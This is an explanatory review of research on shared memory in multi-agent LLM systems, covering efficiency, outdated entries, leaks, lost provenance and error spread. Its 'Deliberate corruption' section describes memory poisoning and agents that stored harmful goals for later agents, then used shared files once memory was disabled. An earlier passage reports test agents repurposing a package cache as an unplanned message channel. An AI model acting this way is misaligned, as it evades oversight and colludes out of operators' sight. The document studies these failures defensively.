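In experiments, shared memory has saved a lot of work and let agents finish tasks that none could do alone. The evidence that it makes answers more accurate is weaker. Many tests compare a system with memory to one without, so they don't show whether the benefit comes from sharing memory or just from having it. An airline's payments agent, for example, might do better next week only because it kept its own notes.

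### Saving work and reducing errors

Rezazadeh and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test. Each user had a private memory in both versions of the system, which differed only in whether memory was also shared between users. Five simulated users asked six agents questions, and each agent could search one collection of news articles. The questions came from MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions that mostly require facts from several articles. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and a language model compared their answers with the correct ones.

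The researchers measured resource use by counting calls to the article collections. Sharing memory reduced these calls by up to 61% when half the questions were common to all five users, and by 59% when three quarters were. Average accuracy stayed above 90% with sharing and was about the same or slightly lower without it.

Much of the saving could come from users asking identical questions. If half of each user's questions are ones that all five users ask, looking up each shared question once instead of five times saves 40% of the calls. If three quarters are shared, it saves 60%. An organisation whose staff rarely ask the same questions should therefore expect a smaller saving. The call count also excludes the work of writing entries and searching the memory.

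There is a simple reason why accuracy hardly changed: a reused finding keeps its errors. Suppose agents answer a share *h* of the questions from memory, with error rate *m*, and the rest by a new search, with error rate *s*. The overall error rate is

*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × *s*.

Sharing reduces errors only if answers taken from memory have a lower error rate (*m*) than answers agents work out themselves (*s*). But *m* starts out about equal to *s* and rises as entries go out of date. If *s* is 8% and agents answer 60% of the questions from memory, the overall error rate is 8% while the entries are fresh and 9.2% once *m* reaches 10%.

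An operator could reduce errors by using some of the saved calls to check results. After a 61% reduction, 39 of every 100 calls remain, so the system could repeat each of those searches before storing the result and still make only 78 calls. Rezazadeh and colleagues did not test this.

Their two other tests provide less evidence about accuracy. In one, four users with different permissions worked on 200 business projects, such as finding European markets for skincare products. GPT-4o wrote the projects and simulated the market databases. Sharing reduced the number of calls, but the open-ended questions had no correct answers to score against, and a system can make fewer calls by giving worse answers.

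In the other test, users gained and then lost permissions while the same 100 science questions were repeated many times. Accuracy rose and fell with access. Users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use, so the permission check worked. Calls to resources also tended to fall over time, as expected with repeated questions.

Shared memory can also save time. In *Learning to Share* (2026), teams of agents working in parallel finished tasks an average of 8.4 minutes sooner with a shared memory than without one, and they solved more tasks. Accuracy was higher when a language model filtered the entries than when the teams stored every step, although the filter took extra computation. Saving work may have directly reduced errors, because a team that doesn't have to repeat another team's search can spend its steps on something else.

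### A task that needs two agents

Abrahamsson and colleagues found the clearest effect of sharing when they gave two agents half of a calculation each and measured coordination. Nearly every pair of GPT-6 Astra agents reached the joint answer with a shared store, and no pair did with separate private stores. This held both in the original experiment and when a second researcher rebuilt it.

The two versions differed only in whether an agent's partner could see what it wrote. The agents had the same instructions and commands in both, and they wrote down their half of the calculation in all 50 runs of each.

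But the design made success without sharing practically impossible, since neither agent had the other's number. An agent with both numbers would not have needed a shared memory. The result therefore doesn't show that sharing makes agents better at tasks they can do alone. On such a task, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points from sharing, and it can do worse if it reads a bad entry.

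The experiment is more informative about what makes agents use a store they need. Without the instruction to check the workspace again, GPT-6 Astra agents almost never read each other's entries, and joint successes fell to one in the original experiment and none in the rebuilt one. The agents also wrote less. At least one of the pair stored its half in only 28 of 50 runs in the original experiment and 23 of 50 in the rebuilt one.

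Other models failed for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5 agents seldom stored their half of the calculation, even with the instruction, so they reached the joint answer in none of 50 runs in one implementation and one of 50 in the other. When the researchers put both halves into the store beforehand, the same model succeeded in 48 of 50 runs in one implementation and all 50 in the other, so it could use shared entries once they existed. A company that lets its agents decide what to store may therefore end up with an almost empty memory.

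The wording of the task seems to matter too. When the second researcher wrote new instructions from a general description of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. That version also used a lower reasoning setting, which may explain part of the drop.

### Lessons from earlier tasks

Most shared memories are meant for tasks that an agent could also attempt alone. *G-Memory* (2025) describes a memory that stores a team of agents' conversations, their tasks and outcomes, and general lessons drawn from them. When a new task arrives, the system looks up similar tasks and gives each agent the parts that suit its role. In one example, the agents had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The memory supplied an earlier task, putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent had tried to put the egg in before cleaning it and another had intervened.

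The researchers added this memory and several others to three existing systems for running teams of agents. The scores below are averages over five sets of tasks, including household simulations, planning games and fact-checking, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Memory | AutoGen | DyLAN | MacNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| ChatDev's memory, designed for teams | 46.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 |
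| Voyager's memory, designed for one agent | 53.5 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| G-Memory | 57.2 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

G-Memory raised the averages by 7.8 to 9.9 points. Voyager's memory, designed for a single agent, achieved more than half of that gain in every system. ChatDev's memory made all three systems worse, which *G-Memory* attributes to its storing only the results of past tasks. Retrieving five earlier tasks instead of one or two also lowered the score on household tasks by up to 7.7 points.

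G-Memory's gain over teams without memory is hard to attribute to sharing. G-Memory records whether each earlier attempt succeeded, while a team without memory cannot learn from its earlier attempts. One agent that kept private notes on its successes and failures might have gained as much, but the comparison did not include an agent working alone.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) states a similar limit. It presents ShareMem, in which an agent draws on both its own user's past sessions and lessons from other users. One comparison measures the two sources together, so the result does not show what the other users' lessons added.

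### Notes from a different model

If an airline's bookings agent runs on a small, cheap model and its payments agent on a large one, it is natural to hope that the small model will benefit from the large one's notes. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, found that it can do worse with them than with no notes. Their remedy is to store only what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one:

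1. Two models attempt the same practice problem.
2. The system picks the stronger model's attempt as the better one, unless only the weaker model got the right answer.
3. A language model compares the attempts and writes short rules saying what to do and what to avoid. After a probability problem, for example, a rule might say to work through the cases and not to assume that the events are independent.
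4. The system stores each rule with the type of problem and the names of the two models.
5. When a model meets a new problem, it receives rules for that type of problem from comparisons in which it took part.

The researchers measured accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks. These are the averages:

| Memory | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
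| None | 57.1% | 41.7% | 70.8% |
| The model's own notes | 59.8% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| Notes from the larger Qwen2.5-32B | 55.0% | 36.3% | – |
| Rules from comparing the model's own attempts | 67.5% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Rules from comparing two models' attempts | 71.6% | 53.9% | 79.6% |

For the two Qwen models, most of the gain came without a second model. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10.4 points with rules from its own attempts and by another 4.1 when the rules came from comparisons with the larger model. On one programming set, the larger model did slightly better with rules from its own attempts. Collaboration helped Llama-3-8B most. Comparing its own attempts added only 3.3 points, while comparing them with the larger model's added 12.2.

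It's also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the rules being right. On one programming set, Chang and colleagues swapped the better and worse attempts before writing the rules. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 52.9%, compared with 47.9% without memory and 57.6% when the attempts weren't swapped. Perhaps even a backwards comparison draws attention to the steps where mistakes happen. The scores without memory had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs of this test, so part of the five-point gain may also be chance.

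Adding a third model to the shared memory changed scores little. On the harder mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B went from 67.0% to 66.8%, Llama-3-8B from 42.4% to 43.2%, and the larger Qwen model from 73.8% to 75.0%. There was no sign that a memory keeps improving as more agents contribute.

These models are old and small. In a test of tasks across several simulated apps, the method raised the newer GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 47.7% to 63.3%. The method also needs practice problems whose answers a program can check, or some other way to tell good attempts from bad, which may not exist for a judgement about a refund.

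### Entries that are still valid

A shared memory can reduce errors by steering agents away from outdated entries. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated research projects. In one, a team decides in week 4 to stop using a compound because it is toxic, while one member's log from the same week describes preparing it for the next experiment. An agent that searches only for relevant text could easily retrieve the log and recommend going ahead with the experiment.

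The HiCoMER system separates team decisions from individual notes. When new entries arrive, a language model looks for older ones that conflict with them and revises the version agents will read, while keeping the original text. During a search, HiCoMER ranks entries by relevance and subtracts points from those that seem no longer valid.

The researchers counted how many of the first five entries retrieved were outdated, how many of the relevant team decisions were among those five, and how accurate the resulting decisions were. These are the results for projects on acute lung injury, with an F1 score in the last column:

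| Method | Outdated entries | Team decisions found | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity alone | 45.8% | 51.9% | 41.7 |
| Mem0, a memory product | 28.6% | 70.8% | 57.4 |
| Keeping only recent entries | 23.8% | 49.1% | 47.0 |
| HiCoMER | 14.2% | 84.9% | 64.6 |

With a plain search, about 2.3 of the five entries an agent received were outdated, compared with 0.7 with HiCoMER. Deleting old entries removed many outdated ones, but it also lost about half of the team decisions, some of which were old but still in force.

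*CoMemBench* (2026) describes a related trade-off between giving agents the entries they need and keeping out those that belong to another task or an earlier state of the work. On programming tasks, a shared store with a plain similarity search scored 90.8 for providing the needed entries but only 73.9 for keeping out the others. More elaborate stores did not score higher on every measure.

In a blind comparison, 17 people with research experience rated the usefulness of HiCoMER's output 4.0 out of 5 and Mem0's 3.7. This is some evidence that the improvement matters to readers, but they too were judging simulated projects. GPT-5 generated the records, questions and correct answers from 53 published papers, and the researchers planted 621 conflicts in the records. They also trained HiCoMER on records of the same kind, which may account for part of its lead. Its language model's score for recognising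 conflicts rose from 61.7 before training to 87.9 afterwards.

HiCoMER also treats team decisions as correct. If a team has approved a dangerous procedure and one member's note correctly warns against it, the system could revise the warning to match the decision. The tests could not reveal this problem because their planted conflicts treated team decisions as authoritative. They also did not compare HiCoMER with agents that keep separate memories, so the results show how to improve a shared memory but not whether agents should have one.

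### A record of who was right

A memory can also store how reliable each agent has been. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) records whether each agent was right or wrong on past tasks and uses the record to decide which agents to believe, without the agents exchanging findings. This could help with a weakness of majority voting, which counts an unreliable agent's vote as much as a reliable one's.

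The system represents each task as a list of numbers, so that it can calculate how similar two tasks are. In its simplest form, an agent's score for a new task is

score = Σ *c* × γᵏ × (similarity)².

The sum runs over past tasks. For each one, *c* is +1 if the agent was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *k* is the number of tasks since then. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old results count less. For example, if γ = 0.9 and an agent was right on the last task (similarity 1 to the new one) and wrong on the task before it (similarity 0.8), its score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.424. In a weighted vote, the system adds up the scores of the agents that gave each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

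Feng and colleagues measured accuracy with three small models, one strong in mathematics, one in answering questions from documents and one in programming. On six sets of questions outside these subjects, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen agent | 54.9% |
| The best single agent overall | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| Vote weighted by past reliability | 60.9–61.0% |

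The weighted vote therefore scored a little under two points higher than the ordinary one. That is a real reduction in errors, but a small one for a system that learned after every question which agents had been right. In practice, an airline may not find out whether a refund decision was correct until weeks later, if ever. The method still worked with less feedback, but its accuracy fell as the researchers withheld more of the results.

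The full system adds a central model that also judges the answers. A second record notes which agents tend to be right or wrong together, and is meant to keep the system from treating shared mistakes as independent support. The full system raised accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to 3.1 points.

A track record can also mislead. In another test, the researchers changed which agent was usually right and varied how much of the history reflected the change. When 90% of the history reflected it, the memory improved the accuracy of all five central models, in one case from 46.2% to 71.1%. When the history was evenly mixed, four of the five did two to four points worse with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because the memory accurately recorded an ambiguous history. But users would still get worse answers, and mixed histories are likely in practice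 because operators update their models, and the older records describe the previous versions.

### What the experiments leave out

A direct test of sharing needs two versions that both have memory and differ only in who can read it. The main experiments differ a great deal in this respect:

| Experiment | Main measures | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and colleagues | Cost and accuracy | Shared and private memory |
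| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Coordination | Shared and private memory, on a task that needs sharing |
| *G-Memory* | Accuracy and cost | One team memory, other memories and none |
| Chang and colleagues | Accuracy | Rules from two models, from one model and none |
| Shi and colleagues | Outdated entries and accuracy | Different ways of running a shared memory |
| Feng and colleagues | Accuracy | Reliability records, votes and single agents |

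None of these studies measured consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Chang and colleagues came closest by running their tests three times. With memory, the average score varied less between runs on the two programming sets but not on the mathematics problems. But an average can stay the same even if the model solves different problems each time.

Too few runs can also make small gains look more certain than they are. On one of the programming sets, Qwen2.5-7B's score without memory had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. If two versions both varied that much, the difference between a single run of each would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. The gain of nearly 32 points that Chang and colleagues found on this set is far too large to be due to chance, but many reported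 differences between memory designs are only a few points.

The tests were also short or simulated. The agents that shared a calculation had at most 20 steps, and HiCoMER's twelve-week projects were simulated. Rezazadeh and colleagues write that privacy rules make it hard to collect data from real users, and that they did not study large companies where many people with changing roles use the system at once. A memory that works well after a hundred questions could behave differently after a year, when it holds more entries and more of them are out of date.

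The tests also did not give systems with and without memory equal amounts of computation. On one set of planning games, a team with G-Memory used 1.4 million more tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) than the same team without memory. Chang and colleagues had their models work through 1,000 practice problems for each mathematics set before the test began. A system without memory could use the same resources for extra attempts and a majority vote. However, memory can offset some of the computation it adds. With the stored rules, Qwen2.5-7B needed about half as many rounds of reasoning on the programming tasks.

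Independent replication is rare. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, G-Memory's decision score of 53.8 was higher than plain search's but lower than Mem0's 57.4. The task differed from those in the original paper, so this doesn't refute the earlier results, but it suggests that a lead on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

Abrahamsson and colleagues went further than most by having a second researcher in their group reimplement the experiment without seeing the original code. Both researchers fixed their plans for comparing shared and private memory before collecting the data. Their results agreed closely for GPT-6 Astra but not for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, whose agents succeeded together in 16 of 50 runs in one implementation and 3 of 29 usable runs in the other. In the latter, requests went through a different online service, and the model often sent several commands in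 one reply. The software rejected these replies, which removed many of the agents that were about to write to the store.

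## How shared memory fails

A shared memory passes on mistakes as easily as findings. Suppose all the airline's agents use one store. It can fail in five ways:

- Leakage: an entry reaches an agent that may not see it, as when the baggage agent finds a note about a passenger's illness.
- Staleness: an outdated entry stays in use. The refund limit has risen from $200 to $300, but some agents still apply the old one.
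- Contradiction: the store offers both limits as current, and agents have no sound way to choose.
- Lost provenance: nobody can find out who set the limit, or whether anyone did.
- Spread of errors: one agent misreads the policy, and others act on the misreading.

Margalit and colleagues define all of these except the spread of errors, which other researchers have studied separately.

### Leaks

The simplest leak occurs when a search returns any entry that matches the question, regardless of who is asking. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents revealed one simulated user's entries to another because the system searched a common pool. The system could prevent this by keeping a separate store for each user, filtering searches by owner, or checking each entry's owner before passing the text to the model.

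Ownership checks do not help if an agent puts sensitive information where everyone may read it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred crystallography methods and writes them into a shared playbook. A colleague who is allowed to read the playbook later asks what the group is doing, and the agent's summary reveals an unpublished project. The agent saves the methods to the playbook because it saves anything that improves its work and cannot tell which information is sensitive.

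Permissions also cover only the stores that administrators know about. In July 2026, test agents turned a package cache into a message board that nobody had planned, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Outdated and contradictory entries

Many memory systems add new entries but never replace old ones. *TEPA* (2026) compares such a store with others on 300 questions about facts that had changed. The add-only store answered 58.3% of the questions correctly, while one that replaced old values with new ones answered 89.0% correctly. Stores that kept the old entries but favoured recent ones did no better than the add-only store, scoring between 51% and 58%.

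Replacement was easy in that test because each new entry stated the new fact directly, but often nobody states it. If a passenger mentions moving from Boston to Denver, the entry "prefers flights from Boston" is probably out of date, although no new entry contradicts it. *STALE* (2026) tests language models on 400 scenarios with such implied changes. Models that recognised an outdated memory did not necessarily act on the new information. Questions that assumed the old fact easily misled the models, and they had particular trouble when one change invalidated several other entries.

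Even a good record of an entry's origin does not show whether the entry still applies, so the system needs to record that separately. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a genuine booking confirmation is still traceable after somebody cancels the booking.

Contradictions also come in different kinds. In an example from *LatticeMind* (2026), one agent records a new approval policy while another saves an old note that points to the previous procedure. A third schedules a software rollout for a time that overlaps with one already accepted. The old note is wrong, so the system should discard it, even if it arrived last. The rollout plan is valid but needs a different time.

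*StaleBench* (2026) reports that sorting entries by date, so that the current one comes first, works when the dates are accurate, except for the facts that change most often. But the model also reads the old entries further down the list. In a controlled test, two systems put the same entry first for every question, yet their scores differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the model could not see the dates. Checking only the first search result would not have revealed this difference. Removing old entries prevents them from contradicting the current one, provided the system recognises that two entries concern the same fact and receives them in the right order.

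### Lost sources

Provenance often disappears when software condenses many entries into a few, and Ding and colleagues say it is usually the first thing lost. Suppose three agents read the same mistaken email and each writes an entry about it. If the software summarizes these entries as "several reports confirm the problem," it turns one source into several, and nobody can tell from the summary that the reports all came from one email.

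*Compaction Laundering* (2026) measures what coding agents lose when they condense their own long sessions. The researchers planted a claim and had three agents condense the text five times in a row, with 18 trials for each agent. The claim survived in 72%, 94% and 89% of the trials, and if it survived the first round, it survived all five. One agent, pi, never kept the claim's source. Another, Gemini CLI, kept it in 11% to 28% of trials, depending on the round. Most of the loss therefore occurred in the first round, and further rounds did not make the claim look more certain. The agents were condensing private notes, but a shared store that condenses its entries could lose sources in the same way.

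When a shared memory entry lacks its source, agents can treat it as more authoritative than it is. "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" might be company policy, one manager's preference or an agent's guess. The wording is the same in each case, so checking it later cannot recover a source that the system has discarded. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the source when an agent writes the entry and whenever software condenses it.

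### A test of a working service

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service made by Caura.ai, for all four problems. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, and the same group built the test program, ArgusFleet, so the study is not an independent audit. However, it reports serious faults, and the group has published the logs.

The best result concerned provenance. The program wrote 50 chains of four entries each: an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check of the remedy. It then rebuilt all 50 chains correctly from the last entry, with the right author at every step. Because the program had supplied the links itself, the result shows that MemClaw preserves correct links, but not that working agents would record them. The program also had to write slowly, because MemClaw accepts at most ten entries per second from one customer and had rejected some entries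 in the middle of chains in faster runs.

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw for leaks with four groups of six agents. One agent in each group wrote one secret for its group and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for each of the eight secrets. Of these 192 searches, 164 should have found nothing, but MemClaw returned the secret in 72 of them (44%), even though each request named the agent's group as a filter. It also failed to return the secret in 4 of the 28 searches where the agent was allowed to see it. The searches used a key that was valid for the customer's whole account, so the test shows that the filter failed, not that an agent with restricted access could get around its restrictions. In a different test, agents outside a group found none of its entries in 80 searches, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

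A low-privilege agent was also able to open another group's entry by giving the entry's ID number. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched the entry checked only whether the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. Caura.ai fixed this the next day. Low-privilege agents then failed in all 36 attempts to open other groups' entries, while agents with the necessary privileges succeeded in all 36 of theirs.

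For contradictions, the program wrote 200 pairs of conflicting entries, such as two different regions for the same billing service. MemClaw stored both entries in 90 of the pairs, and in all 90 it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But a filter meant to keep out duplicates had rejected 206 of the 400 entries. On the airline's store, this could happen as follows:

1. The store contains "The refund limit is $200".
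2. An agent writes "The refund limit is $300".
3. The duplicate filter compares the two texts, finds them almost identical and rejects the new one.
4. The contradiction detector examines only stored entries, so it never receives the new limit and finds no conflict.
5. All the agents go on using $200.

The filter correctly recognises similar texts and the detector correctly resolves the conflicts it receives, but together they keep out the corrections that the store most needs. Testing either part alone would not reveal this, and neither would searching for contradictions. The researchers never found two competing entries marked as current, but they would also find none in a store that rejects corrections.

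Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates. They also note that some rejected texts were exact copies because the test program did not vary its wording enough, so the filter may reject fewer corrections in ordinary use. They tested only one customer account and did not compare MemClaw with other products.

### Usefulness, access and deletion

A memory can avoid leaks by refusing every question, so a test of leaks also has to measure whether the system is useful. *GATEMEM* (2026) does this with 91 simulated histories from four domains: medical, office, education and household. An average history has 223 messages and 13 people with different roles, and facts and permissions change along the way. The researchers stopped at certain points to ask a total of 2,218 questions, which gave three measures:

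- Usefulness (*U*) is the share of legitimate questions that get a complete and current answer.
- Access violations (*A*) are the share of improper questions for which the system reveals protected information or fails to restrict its answer.
- Deletion failures (*F*) are the share of questions about deleted information for which the system reveals or confirms it, or does not reply that it has no such memory.

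The overall score is *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*). For example, GPT-5.4 with the full medical history scored 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977, or about 80%. A system that refuses everything scores zero because its *U* is zero.

These are the averages over the four domains with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Usefulness | Access violations | Deletion failures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history in the context window | 85.0% | 18.5% | 6.5% | 64.9% |
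| Search | 55.7% | 21.7% | 15.3% | 37.0% |
| Search with information on permissions | 43.6% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| A-Mem | 57.1% | 22.5% | 16.7% | 37.1% |
| Mem0 | 32.8% | 15.9% | 11.1% | 24.1% |
| ReMeM-I | 41.4% | 21.4% | 16.1% | 27.4% |
| ReMeM-S | 40.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% | 26.3% |

The last four are dedicated memory systems, and only A-Mem did as well as a plain search. Adding information about the requester and the access rules to the search reduced violations, but it also made the system refuse or miss more legitimate questions. The best overall scores were 80.1% for medical, 67.9% for office, 71.0% for education and 68.5% for household. All four came from models that were given the whole history, and the office, education and household scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

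That method will not suit most companies, because an average history is only about 5,000 tokens long, at about 24 tokens per message, and a company's agents could write that much in a day. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, older model, answered 88.3% of the legitimate office questions correctly when it had the full history. But it committed violations on 69.0% of the improper questions and failed on 64.9% of the questions about deleted information, so its overall score was 9.6%.

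Many violations came from indirect questions. In one medical history, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. Two memory systems labelled their answers as redacted but still named the kind of chart. Deletion often failed in a similar way when somebody asked a yes-or-no question about the deleted detail. Checking permissions before a search does not prevent these leaks if the model also draws on entries it may use but should not repeat to the person asking.

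### How one agent's error reaches others

An error in a memory store does damage when agents follow what they read there, as they often do. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. This is useful if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake, and its new output then goes into the store as another example.

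They tested an agent for medical records, a driving agent and one that detects network attacks. Each began with 100 or 180 entries, and the researchers varied what it could add:

| New entries | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

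The agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. Strict selection worked best in every case, but it required knowing the right answers. When a language model judged what to store instead, the driving agent did worse than with its original memory. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Each agent also had its own memory, whereas in a shared store one agent's bad examples would reach the others.

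Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can return after the bad entry is deleted. Suppose an agent concludes from one failed payment that the bank rejects all refunds to foreign cards. Later agents read this rule and stop attempting these refunds. Their records now contain no successful refund to a foreign card, so an agent that summarises those records may arrive at the same false rule, even if somebody has deleted the original.

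Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of memory with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The average success rate over the nine combinations of model and task type was 40.6% for an agent without memory and 53.5% for one that kept records of past attempts. Adding stored rules to the records lowered the rate to 49.3%. The best method, at 59.9%, kept only the records, wrote new guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards. Stored rules are not always harmful, since the strongest model did better with them than with records alone on two of the three types of task. The evidence that errors return in new rules is indirect, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. Wang and colleagues, like Xiong and colleagues, studied agents that learned from their own experience.

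In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent eventually did, even in teams where some agents were assigned to review the work. However, the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which language models learn to follow, so an ordinary mistake in a message would probably spread less.

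Xie and colleagues describe the process with a model like those used for epidemics. In each round, an agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ. An agent that does not hold it reads messages from others, and each sender that holds the error passes it on with probability β. An agent that reads *m* such senders therefore adopts the error with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ.

In a team where the agents all exchanged messages with each other, the researchers estimated that an agent with one mistaken sender has a 37% chance of adopting the error in each round (β = 0.37), and that an agent that has adopted it has a 2.5% chance of dropping it (δ = 0.025). The chance of adopting the error rises to 60% with two mistaken senders and 90% with five. If every agent reads *k* others, a rare error initially spreads when β × *k* is greater than δ, which is true here even if each agent reads only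 one other.

How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it first. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor coordinates the workers, the error reached every agent if it started with the supervisor but only 9.7% of agents if it started with a worker. Early correction limits the damage. When somebody intervened at the second step, the agents had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth.

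These agents sent messages and did not use a lasting store. An error in a shared entry could spread more widely, because agents that start work months later can still find the entry, but a correction to it would reach them too.

### Why teams of agents fail

Errors that spread are only one reason teams of agents fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of runs by seven popular systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Better memory might help when an agent loses part of a conversation, but not when it stops before finishing its task.

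Later cases suggest how errors get past the other members of a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, later agents based a confident estimate on evidence from earlier agents without checking whether it had any substance. In another, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. These single cases do not show how common such failures are.

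Keeping agents' information separate prevents some failures but introduces others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost conversation history, unexpected resets and repeated steps, as Cemri and colleagues define them, arise only when agents share a process. But agents that work for different people and hold private information fail in other ways, which Cemri and colleagues could not have found because the agents they studied shared a workspace.

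### Deliberate corruption

An attacker may also plant a false entry by writing it directly to the store, persuading an agent to save it, or getting an agent to treat an ordinary remark as an established fact. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* stresses that each method needs a different check, even though the result looks the same to a later reader. The survey of memory security also describes agents that saved their harmful goals for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory, some agents used shared files instead.

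Xie and colleagues planted false claims in messages and measured how often they reached the team's final result. Bare claims did so in under 12% of runs in nearly every setting, compared with 32% to 100% of runs for claims made to look authoritative. This suggests that agents judge a claim partly by its apparent source, which is a further reason to keep reliable records of where claims come from.

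Their defence splits each message into claims and compares these with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradictions to the sender, and either checks new claims or passes them on marked as uncertain. This kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Checking takes extra time and computation, so an operator can limit it to the agents whose messages have the most influence. For a shared store, *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes tracing each entry back to its sources, so that the system can lower its trust in everything that came from a corrupted one.

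### Longer memories and cooperation

Even accurate memory can make agents cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, in games of up to 500 rounds. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every memory length.

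The agents remembered each other's past moves but did not share a store of findings, so the study does not show that agents with a shared memory of refund rules would stop cooperating. Its results may apply to a store that records how agents have treated each other, since one selfish move stayed visible for many rounds and could provoke repeated retaliation.

The content of the memory mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, the agents became much more cooperative. Training could also counteract the effect. After the researchers trained Mistral-7B, one of the affected models, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from a single game, its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history rose in all four games, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points.

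## Explicit rules and logic inside a shared memory

Many of these failures are hard to prevent because memory entries are ordinary text, so a program cannot easily tell whether two entries are about the same thing. One remedy is to combine the two proposals, so that agents write facts in a fixed form and a symbolic component determines which facts enter the store, which replace others, who may read them and what follows from them.

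Facts in a shared memory are usually stored as triples of subject, relation and value, such as (flight 12, departs from, gate B4). A set of triples is called a knowledge graph, because triples about the same thing link up into a network.

### From an email to a flagged conclusion

Suppose the airline's store still contains the payments agent's finding that the bank rejects refunds to expired cards. The bookings agent has read it and added a conclusion, "Ask for a new card before refunding". In June the bank writes that it now accepts these refunds.

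1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the email and writes the triple (bank, refunds to expired cards, accepted), with the date and a link to the email.
2. **Conflict.** A rule finds a stored triple with the same subject and relation but the value "rejected". Somebody has declared that this relation can have only one value at a time, so the two triples conflict.
3. **Replacement.** The email is newer and comes from the bank itself, so the system marks the older triple as replaced. It keeps the text in case someone asks why passengers had to provide new cards in May.
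4. **Flagging.** The bookings agent's conclusion names the replaced triple as its source. The system follows this link and marks the conclusion as needing a check.

Storing entries as triples helps with a fault that Margalit and colleagues found in MemClaw, whose duplicate filter rejected corrections because they closely resembled the entries they corrected. A corrected triple can have the same subject and relation as the original, but its value is different, so it is clearly not a duplicate.

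The flagging step dates from truth maintenance systems, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that such a system labels each belief IN or OUT and records what justifies it. When a premise is labeled OUT, the beliefs that depended on it are too, unless they have another justification. If the airline's own policy also required a valid card, the bookings agent's conclusion would stay IN even after the bank changed its mind.

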